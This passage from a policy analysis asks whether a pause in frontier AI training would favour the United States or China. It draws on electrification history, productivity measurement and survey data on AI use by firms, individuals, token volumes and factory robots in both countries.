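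A lead frozen by a pause might still lose value over time. If no better model arrived, defenders would gradually fix the flaws that existing models could find, and each search would turn up fewer. This could take years, because maintainers are slow to patch and users are slow to install updates. It would also depend on organizations getting better at maintenance, which is a form of adoption.

### The restart of training

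The argument about self-improving AI mostly concerns the end of a pause. Anthropic expects that a lab with more compute will run more experiments and find better training methods, and that models will do a growing share of this research. An advantage in compute would then produce an advantage in methods, and through it a durable lead in AI.

Even without AI self-improvement, when each country restarts training could matter more than the gap between them when the pause began. Suppose China is three months behind at the start of a pause, and progress later resumes at its old speed. If the United States restarts six months before China, its lead grows to nine months. If China restarts six months before the United States, by agreement or by breaking the rules, it moves three months ahead. With self-improvement, the country that restarts first would gain even more.

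Unless the rule banned it, laboratories could also use existing models to devise better training methods, test those methods on small models, and have them ready for when the pause ended. The country with the better existing models would have an advantage in this work. Officials who expected a short pause might prefer such preparation to the slow work of reorganizing hospitals and factories to use AI.

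The evidence on automated research is mixed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take the prospect of it seriously but point out that most evaluations use tasks where success is easy to check. They see a growing gap between AI's results on those tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve. Agents may also be able to speed up a laboratory's work without producing publishable papers.

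Even a large lead after a restart would take time to change the economic balance. In Sytsma's simulations, an intelligence explosion typically took about ten years to produce an extreme income gap. Meanwhile, a country that had spent the pause on adoption might put the next generation of models to use faster than the country that trained them.

The belief that restarting frontier training would be decisive could be dangerous even if it were wrong. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that a country that feared its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack the rival's data centers. Near the end of a pause, each government would have to judge whether the other had already secretly resumed training.

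### Better models and easier adoption

A weak model often needs a programmer to break a job into steps, supply the right documents and catch mistakes, while a stronger one can work from a general instruction and an ordinary folder of files. If that is typical, apparent diffusion capacity partly reflects how much help the models need.

Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, say that nobody used DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, for economically valuable work. They say the newer Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that produced most of Anthropic's growth. "Nobody" must be an exaggeration, but price and access don't explain the change, because R1 was also free to download. The comparison fits the fashion for DeepSeek machines in Chinese hospitals, which faded within months.

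This evidence supports a weaker claim than Anthropic's, however. The models that became useful were still some distance behind the frontier. Users could choose the cheapest model that was good enough for the job. AISI estimated that one of its simulated attacks cost about $85 to run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. If both countries' models were good enough for most office and factory work when a pause began, the leader would keep its advantage in adoption only for the harder jobs.

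### From a better model to national power

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) criticizes Amodei's September essay mainly for leaving out a step. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would put Beijing in a position to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard calls this an "incomplete link chain" because someone still has to design the drones, obtain the minerals, build the factories and organize the military units, and a higher benchmark score provides none of those things.

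He agrees that the United States can't stop developing AI while China continues, and accepts that a system that could attack American infrastructure undetected would be a serious advantage. He wants anyone who claims a lead to say which ability it concerns, whether it works outside a benchmark, whether it can defeat the other side's countermeasures, and how long it will last. For example, the United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI in more factories and hospitals. He aims his criticism at fears of a Chinese lead, but it applies equally to hopes for an American one.

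Mythos Preview met some of his conditions. It had a specific ability that worked on real software and that few others had at first. But the lead lasted only months, and its value depended on how much software people repaired.

Anthropic responds that some abilities take very little work to deploy. It argues that once a model can find vulnerabilities, select targets or coordinate swarms, a government can put it into the field in weeks rather than years. This is plausible for vulnerabilities, because the attack is itself software. It is less convincing for swarms, because a government with a better model would still need enough drones. The capability argument is therefore strongest for digital attack and espionage, and weaker wherever the result depends on physical production.

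A pause would answer Bauschard's question about how long a lead lasts, at least if it kept each country at its own level, because the lead could then last as long as the pause. The other conditions would still apply, and a lead that can't overcome countermeasures has little military value however long it lasts.

### Whether AI resembles earlier technologies

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organizational change will limit the pace of its effects more than progress in capabilities will. In their example of medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They don't treat such limits as fixed. A country that found a way to make trials faster would get more new treatments out of the same AI.

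If Kapoor and colleagues are right, most of the competition would continue during a pause. Both countries would still have institutions to reform, and a small difference between models would matter less than a large difference in how quickly hospitals, firms and ministries changed. Kapoor and colleagues have a stake in this view, since their essay announces a research organization devoted to these bottlenecks. They also don't apply it to the balance between the United States and China.

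The dispute depends largely on whether AI behaves like earlier general-purpose technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. Factories had to reorganize around electric motors before they gained much from them, and no motor could redesign the factory or invent a better motor. Anthropic expects AI to help both redesign workplaces and invent its successors. If it does, inventing the technology and spreading it are no longer separate activities, and the leading country's advantage could grow in a way that neither Ding's theory nor leading-sector theory describes.

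Frontier capability may matter more for some uses than for others. An attacker can start using a better model with little reorganization, while a hospital or a shipyard would have to reorganize a great deal first.

A pause would provide evidence on this question. If organizations kept finding valuable new uses for models that no longer improved, their own slowness must have been holding adoption back. If they soon stopped finding new uses, the models' limits were the more important constraint.

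## Whether adoption speeds up or stalls when models stop improving

There has been no pause to observe, so the best evidence on whether organizations would keep finding uses for existing models comes from earlier technologies and from firms that use AI now. Organizations usually take years to adopt a new technology, often for reasons unrelated to its quality. A pause would give them time to catch up, but they would have to work with whatever faults the models had when the pause began.

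### How long factories took to adopt electricity

American factories could buy electric motors from the early 1880s, yet by 1900 motors supplied less than 5 percent of their mechanical power, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Paul David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000) puts the share at about 11 percent in 1904. It passed 50 percent only around 1920. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) dates the whole shift to electric power from 1880 to 1930.

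The delay came mostly from the buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the plant, and belts and gears carried the power to each machine. Many owners who bought electric motors kept this system and used each motor to turn a shaft for a group of machines. The large gains came when owners gave every machine its own motor. They could then remove the overhead shafts, put up lighter single-story buildings, place machines in the order materials passed through the plant, and alter one department without stopping the others.

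*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) explains why factory owners waited so long to switch to electricity. An old plant that still worked was not worth tearing down, and electricity was expensive. Its real price fell by only 1.3 percent a year between 1892 and 1902, but by about 10 percent a year between 1912 and 1920. Wages also rose sharply once World War I and new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and companies in the 1920s had money to build new plants. By 1929 electricity supplied nearly 80 percent of factory power. Manufacturing output per unit of labor and capital had grown by less than 1 percent a year for three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

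David writes that engineers had the main components of a universal electricity supply in place by about 1903, so the surge in productivity began some 16 years later. In the meantime, power became much cheaper and owners learned how to build around it. A pause would be similar if models stayed as capable as they are while inference got cheaper. The comparison is loose because engineers kept improving motors and power stations, and Ding's historical cases have the same weakness. David also warns that nobody can infer the future path of one technology from the path of an earlier one.

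### Why productivity may fall first

A firm that reorganizes around a new technology has to spend time and money before it gains anything. In their 2018 working paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, show how this distorts the statistics. Economists estimate productivity growth as a remainder:

productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labor's share of income × labor growth)

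Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each make one unit a month, and it assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. Output drops to 90, and statisticians record a 10 percent fall in productivity. But the ten employees were making valuable things, such as new procedures and a usable database, which the statisticians did not count as output. When the redesign is finished, all 100 employees return to production and make 115 units. Statisticians record a 28 percent gain from the low point, though output is only 15 percent higher than before the redesign. Part of that 15 percent is a return on the redesign, which the statisticians did not count as capital either. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, and its graph over time dips and then climbs like the letter J.

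Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) used share prices to estimate the value of this hidden investment. If investors value a firm at much more than its buildings and equipment, the difference may reflect procedures and skills that don't appear in its accounts. They calculated that counting the hidden investment connected with computers and software would put American productivity 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017. The method depends on investors valuing firms roughly correctly, which is a risky assumption during a boom.

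The dip is partly a real loss of productivity, not just an error in the statistics. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021 to track American manufacturing plants. Plants were initially 1.33 percent less productive for each additional standard deviation of AI use on the paper's index. For plants whose decision to use AI depended on whether they had people with AI skills, the estimated loss was about 44 percent. The plants accumulated half-finished goods, bought robots and cut staff. Older plants lost the most productivity, and about half of their loss came from dropping management practices that had worked well.

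On average, early adopters that survived went on to grow faster than other plants. Among younger plants, each additional standard deviation of AI use was associated with about 2 percent higher growth in labor productivity from 2017 to 2021. The data can't show when a typical plant recovers its losses, and they cover the years before most firms had access to chatbots or AI agents. Today's software may be easier to install than a machine-vision system on a production line, but a plant would still have to change its procedures to benefit much.

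Economists disagree about where the United States is on the curve. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports that Brynjolfsson, who co-founded an AI consulting firm, put American productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 percent, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He said the country was entering a "harvest phase". CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* offers another explanation, that firms had kept too many workers through 2021 and then let their hours shrink. Six measures of how much AI an industry uses or could use did not predict where productivity had accelerated by 2024, but the number of surplus workers predicted where hours shrank. This is better evidence than the national total, but it can't rule out gains inside particular firms or since 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* likewise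 describes productivity gains in narrow tasks and early, mixed evidence for whole economies.

The J-curve would make the effects of a pause hard to judge while it lasted. A country that spent two years reorganizing its factories might look less productive at the end than a rival that had changed nothing, so officials on both sides could draw the wrong conclusion.

### Why a freeze could speed adoption

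If models stopped improving, firms would have a stable product to build around. David thinks computers illustrate the harm constant change can do. In the 1970s, companies bought machines that did only word processing. In the mid-1980s they switched to personal computers, which could do many jobs and ran new software every few years. Owning one could cost ten times its purchase price, much of it for support and learning. David wrote that "the disruptive effects of relentless innovation" kept office routines from becoming settled and efficient.

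Similarly, a company that uses AI writes instructions and tests for one model and has its lawyers and security staff approve the result, but a few months later the vendor replaces the model. During a pause, the company could keep the same setup for years, and an industry could train people to audit it. Still, the American productivity boom of the 1990s came while computers were improving very quickly, so constant change may make adoption harder without preventing it.

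A pause would also remove a reason to delay adoption. Suppose a system costs $1 million to install and saves $600,000 a year, while next year's version will cost the same and save $1 million a year. Over three years, a firm that installs now gains $800,000 after costs. A firm that waits a year gains $1 million, because it gets two years of the larger saving. If a pause keeps the better version from arriving in those three years, waiting yields only $200,000, so the firm does better by installing now.

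No direct evidence shows that many firms postpone adopting AI in this way. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Productivity and Uptake in Firms, the 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) summarizes the obstacles that American manufacturers named in a Census survey covering 2021: cost, no clear use and a lack of skills. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) adds unsuitable computer systems and the fear that an AI product will take sales from a company's existing products. Neither list includes waiting for a better model. Customers can often replace one model with another inside the same software, which weakens the reason to wait.

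Anthropic's revenue growth is evidence that companies were not widely putting off AI purchases to wait for better models. In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said revenue had grown from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. Customers bought more even though every model they used was soon out of date. One company's sales can't show how many other firms held back, but they make it unlikely that waiting was the main obstacle to adoption.

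A shortage of skilled labor is a more common complaint, and a pause might free some workers. Laboratories could spare few researchers compared with the number of factories and hospitals that need help. Engineers at ordinary companies might matter more, because they now spend part of their time moving from one model to the next, though nobody seems to have measured how much. Fortune (2026) reports that IBM, after cutting thousands of jobs, announced it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States because workplaces built around AI needed more people.

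Existing models also have abilities that most customers don't use. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that, among subscribers on the same ChatGPT plan, those at the 95th percentile used seven times as much computation for reasoning as the median subscriber. Among active users of the company's paid Enterprise product, 19 percent had never tried its data analysis and 14 percent had never used a reasoning model.

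heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI treats heavier use as if it were higher productivity, and that OpenAI itself would benefit from heavier use. The objection is fair, since someone who asks for a recipe doesn't need much reasoning. The Enterprise figures are harder to dismiss, because employers had paid for those tools. They support the view that Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School gave to Knowledge at Wharton, that AI development could stop today and people would still face ten years of disruption while they worked out how to use it. Such a gap would narrow during a pause even if adoption went no faster than before, simply because the models had stopped moving ahead.

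### Gains without new training

Better software around a model can make it much more useful. Amodei said that large companies were adopting Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, much faster than they had adopted plain access to its models. The models also improved over that period, so the tool can't explain all of the faster adoption. He also said that individual programmers and startups began using such products many months before large companies did. The large companies had access to the same model, so the delay must have come from within them. Lawyers and security staff had to approve the product, and executives had to justify the expense and plan how to introduce it to thousands of developers. A pause would give companies time to finish this work.

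Firms can also gain by changing the work around a model. If AI drafts a contract in a minute but a lawyer still takes two days to review it, drafting it even faster saves almost no time. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas expects such bottlenecks to hide AI's benefits until firms reorganize, train their staff and get better tools. Firms can do all of this without a more capable model.

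The cost of AI might also fall during a pause. Fortune cites Bryan Catanzaro, an Nvidia vice president, as saying that AI still cost far more than human labor. Chips freed from research might help lower that cost, and engineers could find cheaper ways to run the same models. They could even train smaller models that matched the old ones, if the rule restricted only greater capability. The fall in electricity prices before the 1920s suggests that lower costs could matter as much to adoption as a better product.

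### Why a freeze could stall adoption

Some uses may not be adopted until models are more reliable. In the same interview, Amodei said that models' weakness at operating a computer screen was "actually blocking deployment". Scores on one test of this skill had risen from about 15 percent to between 65 and 70 percent in 15 months, but he thought reliability still had to pass a certain point. Models have improved since then, but a pause that began now would still leave their remaining errors in place.

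Small error rates matter when a job has many steps. A model that completes each step correctly 98 percent of the time finishes 20 steps without a mistake in about 67 percent of attempts (0.98^20). A checker that catches half of the errors raises accuracy to 99 percent per step and the success rate for the whole job to about 82 percent. At 99.5 percent per step, the success rate is about 90 percent. A firm might be able to add the checker during a pause, but going from 99 to 99.5 percent per step might require a new model. In that case, a bank that needed a 90 percent success rate would keep its human staff during the pause.

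Patel objected more broadly that "diffusion is cope", an excuse people give when a model can't do the job. He argued that employers hire people all the time, even though a new employee is much harder to find, vet and train than a copy of an AI model. If models were as useful as employees, firms would take them on more readily. When he tried using AI for tasks such as choosing clips from a transcript, he rated the results seven out of ten, and he couldn't teach the model to improve as he would teach an editor.

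Amodei replied that a model can learn a lot from the documents it receives with a request, and that laboratories were working on models that learn on the job. A strict pause could block some of that work. To let a model use much longer documents, laboratories have to train it on documents of that length, and learning permanently from its work might require changing its parameters. Whether a pause allowed such updates could matter more for offices than whether it allowed another general model.

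A pause would also interrupt the exchange between users and developers. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes invention, product development, adoption and wider diffusion as steps that feed back into one another. When hospitals report that a model misreads a certain kind of scan, its developer can normally fix the error in the next version. During a pause the developer could change the software around the model, but some fixes would have to wait until the pause ended.

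Investment might weaken too. Amodei told Patel that he has to order data centers a year or two ahead, and that a company that bought $1 trillion of compute a year would go bankrupt if its revenue reached only $800 billion. If a pause lowered forecasts, companies might cancel orders and investors might stop funding the startups that install AI in ordinary firms. But the economist Michael Spence argues that returns on today's investments depend on adoption across the economy, so investors who wanted their money back would have to pay for that adoption. It is unknown which effect would be larger. American factories finished electrifying in the 1920s, when money for new plants was plentiful. A pause that set off a slump could therefore delay adoption even if the models were good enough.

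Executives might feel less urgency to adopt AI during a pause. According to Amodei, some companies find the product so useful that they take shortcuts in their normal purchasing process. Announcements of better models probably help keep AI on company boards' agendas, and a pause would end them. There is no direct evidence on how much this matters, but the obstacles that manufacturers named suggest that many need a clearer use for AI more than encouragement. The Technology Policy Institute notes that plants with higher productivity in 2019 were less likely to be using AI in 2021. A pause would not give manufacturers that are already doing well a new reason to change, and like the owner of a sound steam factory, they may see little reason to do so.

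The closest thing to a real test was an informal lull in August 2026, described in Siegler (2026), *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* Safety concerns had led both Anthropic and OpenAI to hold models back. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon had said they were content to let others lead at the frontier, and customers were complaining about cost. Siegler wondered whether a capable enough model at a reasonable price would now matter more than the best one. But the lull had lasted only weeks and buyers could still expect better models soon, so it provides almost no evidence about a pause that everyone believed would last for years.

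Adoption would probably speed up in some kinds of work and stall in others. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) applies the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory, in which the weakest or least replaceable part of a process limits the whole. If the weak part is an approval procedure or a bad database, a firm can fix it during a pause, but if it is the model's error rate, the firm may have to wait for a better model.

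### How the length of a pause could decide who leads

Organizations take a long time to adopt AI compared with the length of most proposed pauses. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank told Bloomberg that firms would take "a number of years" to build AI into their work (Fortune, 2026). Amodei thought that even after AI reached the level of "a country of geniuses in a data center", it might take one to five years to bring in trillions of dollars. In a one-year pause, a country's existing level of adoption would therefore matter most, but over five years the speed of adoption would matter more.

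Economists often describe the spread of a technology with a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, fastest at 50 percent adoption, and then levels off. The odds of adoption are the number of adopters divided by the number of non-adopters. If 20 percent of firms have adopted AI, the odds are 20/80, or 0.25. On a logistic curve, the odds grow by a factor of e^(rt) over t years, where r is the speed of adoption.

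Suppose 20 percent of firms in country A have adopted AI, with r = 0.3, and 15 percent in country B, with r = 0.5. After one year, A's odds are 0.25 × e^0.3, or about 0.34, so its adoption rate is 25 percent, while B's is 23 percent. B passes A after about 1.7 years and leads by 44 percent to 38 percent after three.

The numbers change if the pause affects adoption. In the table, "faster" raises both countries' r by half, and "slower" cuts it by half. The last row keeps the original speeds but assumes the frozen models are good enough for only 40 percent of firms, so the curves level off there.

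| Effect of the pause | After one year | After three years | B passes A after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A 25%, B 23% | A 38%, B 44% | 1.7 years |
| Faster adoption | A 28%, B 27% | A 49%, B 63% | 1.2 years |
| Slower adoption | A 23%, B 18% | A 28%, B 27% | 3.5 years |
| Ceiling of 40% | A 23%, B 20% | A 28%, B 29% | 2.6 years |

B would overtake A by the end of a two-year pause if adoption continued at the same pace or sped up, but A would keep its initial lead if adoption slowed or reached a low ceiling. The length of a pause can therefore decide which country ends up ahead, and how long B needs to overtake A depends on how the freeze affects firms.

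These speeds are fast by historical standards. The figures for American factories imply an r of about 0.17 between 1899 and 1904 and about 0.14 in the 1920s. At 0.15, a country at 20 percent would need more than nine years to reach 50 percent. David adds that a cost-saving technology raises productivity growth most after adoption passes 50 percent. Even at the invented speeds, B would need about 3.5 years to reach that point and A about 4.6, so a three-year pause would end before either country saw the largest benefit.

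The share of firms that use AI also doesn't show how much they use it. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, found that 22.8 percent of American manufacturing plants used some AI in 2021, but that the share was far lower when weighted by intensity of use. A country could therefore have the larger share of firms using AI and still trail once intensity is counted.

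### Observations that would settle the question

The most direct test would follow the same firms before and after a freeze and measure how much completed work they did with AI. If r rose, that would mean firms had needed time or stability. If r fell, the firms' records of abandoned projects could show whether the cause was model errors or a lack of data, permissions or staff. Researchers would also have to account for price changes, since a pause might make AI cheaper.

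Some of this evidence could be gathered before any pause. When a laboratory releases a new model, some customers stay with the old one, and the laboratory can see whether they keep adding uses for it. No laboratory appears to have published such figures, and they would be biased anyway, because the customers who stay are probably those the old model suits. A trial could avoid this bias by promising a randomly chosen half of its firms the same model for two years and giving the other half every upgrade.

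Either study would have to measure finished work, because people misjudge how AI affects their productivity. Patel recalled a 2025 study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI, although their measured productivity fell by about 20 percent.

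## Who is ahead in business and industrial use

In a pause of a year or two, much would depend on how widely each country already used AI when the pause began. No published figure measures business use the same way in both countries. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* describes internationally comparable data as scarce, and the four-country study it summarizes did not include China. Each country's own figures still support conclusions about particular kinds of use, if the reader knows what each figure counts.

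### How many firms use AI

The best American source is the Census Bureau's biweekly Business Trends and Outlook Survey. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) explains that each round goes to 200,000 of 1.2 million businesses, so a given business answers once every 12 weeks. The survey asks whether the business used AI in the last two weeks in "any of its business functions". In the round covering the two weeks to November 1, 2026, 25.0 percent said yes, up from 17.3 percent a year earlier, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that reproduces the Bureau's results.

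The wording of the question can change the result as much as a year of adoption does. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about "producing goods or services", and about 10 percent of firms said yes. The broader question raised the figure to about 18 percent (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" to comply with an executive order. The share dipped from 24.6 to 24.2 percent and then rose again, so the new name seems to have confused few respondents.

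Results differ even more according to who answers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares surveys from late 2025, when about 18 percent of firms had adopted AI but about 41 percent of workers said they used generative AI for work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia that winter and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the Census figure rises from 18 to 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. The United States can therefore appear ahead of China or behind it, depending on which American figure is used.

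The closest Chinese counterpart covers only manufacturing. Wang Weiming, chief engineer of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, said in July 2026 that more than 30 percent of manufacturers above a certain size used AI. Xinhua's *Token economy emerges as a new growth engine* (2026) gives the threshold as 20 million yuan in annual sales, or just under $3 million. In September, a state research center put AI use in "key scenarios" of manufacturing at 34.2 percent, up 5.5 points from a year earlier. *AI use in key manufacturing scenarios passes 34 percent* (Ma and Wang, 2026), which reported the figure, doesn't define the term. The center also found that 10.6 percent of the larger manufacturers used large models, the kind of AI a training pause would freeze.

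| Source | Who answered or what was in scope | What counts as use | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied, from Census data | US employers of every size, except farms | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | Two weeks to November 1, 2026 | 25.0% |
| Willison, from Census data | US firms with 250 or more employees | Same | Average of six rounds to October 4, 2026 | 40.7% |
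| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in the US and three other countries | The firm actively uses AI | Winter 2025–26 | 69% |
| Xinhua, from the industry ministry | Larger Chinese manufacturers | Applies AI, without a definition | First half of 2026 | Above 30% |
| Ma and Wang | Chinese manufacturers | AI in "key scenarios", without a definition | First half of 2026 | 34.2% |
| Ma and Wang | Larger Chinese manufacturers | Large models | First half of 2026 | 10.6% |

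Larger Chinese manufacturers appear to use AI about as often as American firms with 50 to 249 employees, 28 to 34 percent of which use it. But the American rates cover every industry, and Bonney and colleagues found that manufacturing lags behind information, finance and professional services. Chinese manufacturers may therefore be ahead of American ones in using some form of AI. The size of any lead is uncertain, because 22.8 percent of American plants already used AI in 2021 under another Census definition.

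Only about a third of the larger Chinese manufacturers that use AI seem to use a large model. The others presumably rely on older, narrower systems, such as vision software that recognizes one type of fault. Nearly nine in ten larger manufacturers have not adopted a large model, so they could still adopt existing ones during a pause.

The Chinese figures come from a system in which local officials who compete for promotion have a reason to count generously. Ma and Wang's article, written at a manufacturing convention in Anhui's capital, ranks Anhui fifth among the provinces for AI use in key scenarios and seventh for large models. Even so, 34.2 percent is far below the 80 percent that China's planning agency has reported for key industries, so the research center may have applied a stricter test. Only about 10 percent of businesses responded to the American survey while the Bureau was collecting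 its detailed AI questions. Firms that use AI may be more or less willing to answer than other firms, so the survey's figures could be too high or too low.

In both countries, the adoption figures don't measure how extensively a business uses AI. A bakery that wrote one advertisement with a chatbot counts the same as an insurer that has rebuilt its claims department around AI. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of American businesses using AI had it in only one to three of 15 business functions. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52 percent of users, while production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. Yotzov and colleagues found that the executives they surveyed personally used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

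Growth within a single series is easier to interpret than levels from different ones. American adoption rose from 17.3 to 24.6 percent in the 46 weeks before the October rewording, while firms had expected to reach only about 22 percent by the fall. On a logistic curve, that rise implies a speed r of about 0.5. The Chinese rise from 28.7 to 34.2 percent implies about 0.26 if the earlier figure was a year old and 0.51 if it was six months old, and Ma and Wang don't say which. All of these speeds are well above that of electrification in American factories. But both countries reached them while models were improving, and might not sustain them in a pause.

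### Small firms

Ding's theory concerns ordinary firms far from the technology centers, so an American advantage in diffusion should be clearest among small firms. For the United States, Willison's averages to early October 2026 put AI use at 23.3 percent of firms with one to four employees, 21.1 percent of those with five to nine, and 22.1 percent of those with 10 to 19. The largest firms were less than twice as likely to use it.

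Small firms started later. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that AI use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. In May, fewer than 20 percent of the smallest firms used AI, so most of their growth in use came over the summer. It is too early to tell whether they are catching up or will stay behind.

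China has no matching figure. The industry ministry's adoption rate leaves out manufacturers with sales below 20 million yuan, and the National Bureau of Statistics' *Main Contents of the Industrial Statistics Survey System* sets the same threshold for the bureau's regular industrial reports. Private surveys focus on even larger firms. The *Deloitte-HKU AI Adoption Index 2026* is based on answers from just over 100 executives in mainland China and Hong Kong, 44 percent of them from firms with more than 5,000 employees.

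Wenzhou is a city of small private firms that make shoes, valves and eyeglasses. These firms had found AI expensive, technically demanding and hard to put into practice, according to an article printed beside Wei Min's *AI Empowers Manufacturing* (2026). Small American firms would probably report similar problems. Wenzhou's government has built a platform where businesses can use more than a hundred models and pay for what they use. The article doesn't report how many firms use it, so Ding's prediction remains untested among small firms, where it matters most.

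### How many people use AI

The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, estimates that more than 700 million people in China, over half the population, used a generative AI product in the six months to June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). That is up from 602 million in December 2025 and is more than twice the population of the United States.

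China Innovation Watch, a newsletter, compares the December figure, 42.8 percent of the population, with a St. Louis Federal Reserve survey in which 54.6 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI, and concludes that China is behind. But the Chinese figure is a percentage of the whole population, including infants and the very old. China has roughly 960 million people aged 15 to 64. If 85 percent of the 602 million users were in that age group, the Chinese rate would be about 53 percent, almost the same as the American one.

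Microsoft's estimates favor the United States much more clearly. The company records AI activity on more than a billion Windows devices and scales this up to each country's working-age population. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) puts AI use at 26.3 percent in the United States and 15.4 percent in China, apparently for the first half of 2025. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts the American figure at 31.3 percent by the first quarter of 2026, only 21st in the world.

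The Chinese figure is probably too low. Fifteen percent of working-age people is about 148 million, but the Chinese center counted some 249 million users in December 2024. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) warns that coverage is limited in parts of China and that the measure leaves out AI features built into other software. Microsoft adjusts for devices that don't run Windows, and the estimate for China depends heavily on that adjustment because so many people there go online by phone. American laboratories also withhold their main services from mainland China, and the Chinese government blocks several of them, so a list of popular American AI sites would miss most Chinese use.

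How people use AI matters more for the economy than how many have tried it. Among Chinese users, 76 percent ask it questions, 47.8 percent use it on pictures or video, and 32.5 percent use it for work summaries, minutes or slides, according to People's Daily's *Generative AI users in China pass 700 million* (2026). The last group is about 230 million people, though some must be students. The American survey of workers counted any use on the job, so the two results can't show which country's workers rely on AI more.

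### Tokens and revenue

Token counts give more weight to heavy users. People's Daily Online's *Daily token use grows more than a thousandfold* (2026) reports that China's daily token use rose from about 100 billion in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026. TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) puts it above 500 trillion in June. This more than 3.5-fold increase in one quarter could reflect a surge in the use of AI agents, a change in what officials count, or both.

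No equivalent total exists for the United States, and even figures for single companies are hard to compare. According to Huxiu's *Tokens are becoming a new yardstick for the AI economy, but we can't yet count them* (2026), ByteDance's 180 trillion tokens a day is comparable with Google's 107 trillion because both totals use a broad definition. A narrow definition counts only the tokens that outside developers buy, and switching between the two can change one company's figure almost fourfold. Different models also split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens.

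US companies lead in revenue. Huxiu puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $100 billion. ByteDance's AI revenue is about $4 billion a year, although it sells far more tokens to outside developers than the two US companies do. Some Chinese companies are growing fast from a low base. Z.ai reached $1 billion in July 2026, and MiniMax passed $800 million in August, up from about $150 million in February.

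Neither token counts nor spending shows which country gets more work done with AI. Suppose an American law firm buys 10 million tokens for $50 and a Chinese one buys 100 million for $20. The Chinese firm uses ten times as many tokens and spends less than half as much, but the two may have reviewed the same number of contracts. Spending is better evidence in one respect, because a firm that keeps paying presumably thinks the work is worth at least the price. However, the American AI companies earn a good part of their revenue abroad, so that revenue overstates American spending. Still, a gap of 25 to one is hard to explain by price and exports alone, and it is consistent with Ding's remark that Chinese companies are less willing to pay for AI subscriptions.

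Rankings by model origin measure whose models are used, not which country uses AI more. EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026) reports that Chinese models handled nearly 12 times as many tokens as American ones in the last full week of November. The figures appear to come from OpenRouter, so they include use outside both countries. The two countries' models together handled about 26 trillion tokens a day there, roughly 5 percent of China's reported national volume in June.

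### Factory robots

China's lead is easiest to see in factories. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 percent of the world total, while the United States installed almost 38,500. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) breaks down the Chinese total by industry, and the International Federation of Robotics has broken down the American total the same way.

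| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Robots installed in 2025 | 354,000 | Almost 38,500 |
| Car industry, 2025 | 78,900 | 13,500 |
| Electrical and electronics industry, 2025 | 96,400 | About 3,000 |
| Robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2024 | 166 | 307 |
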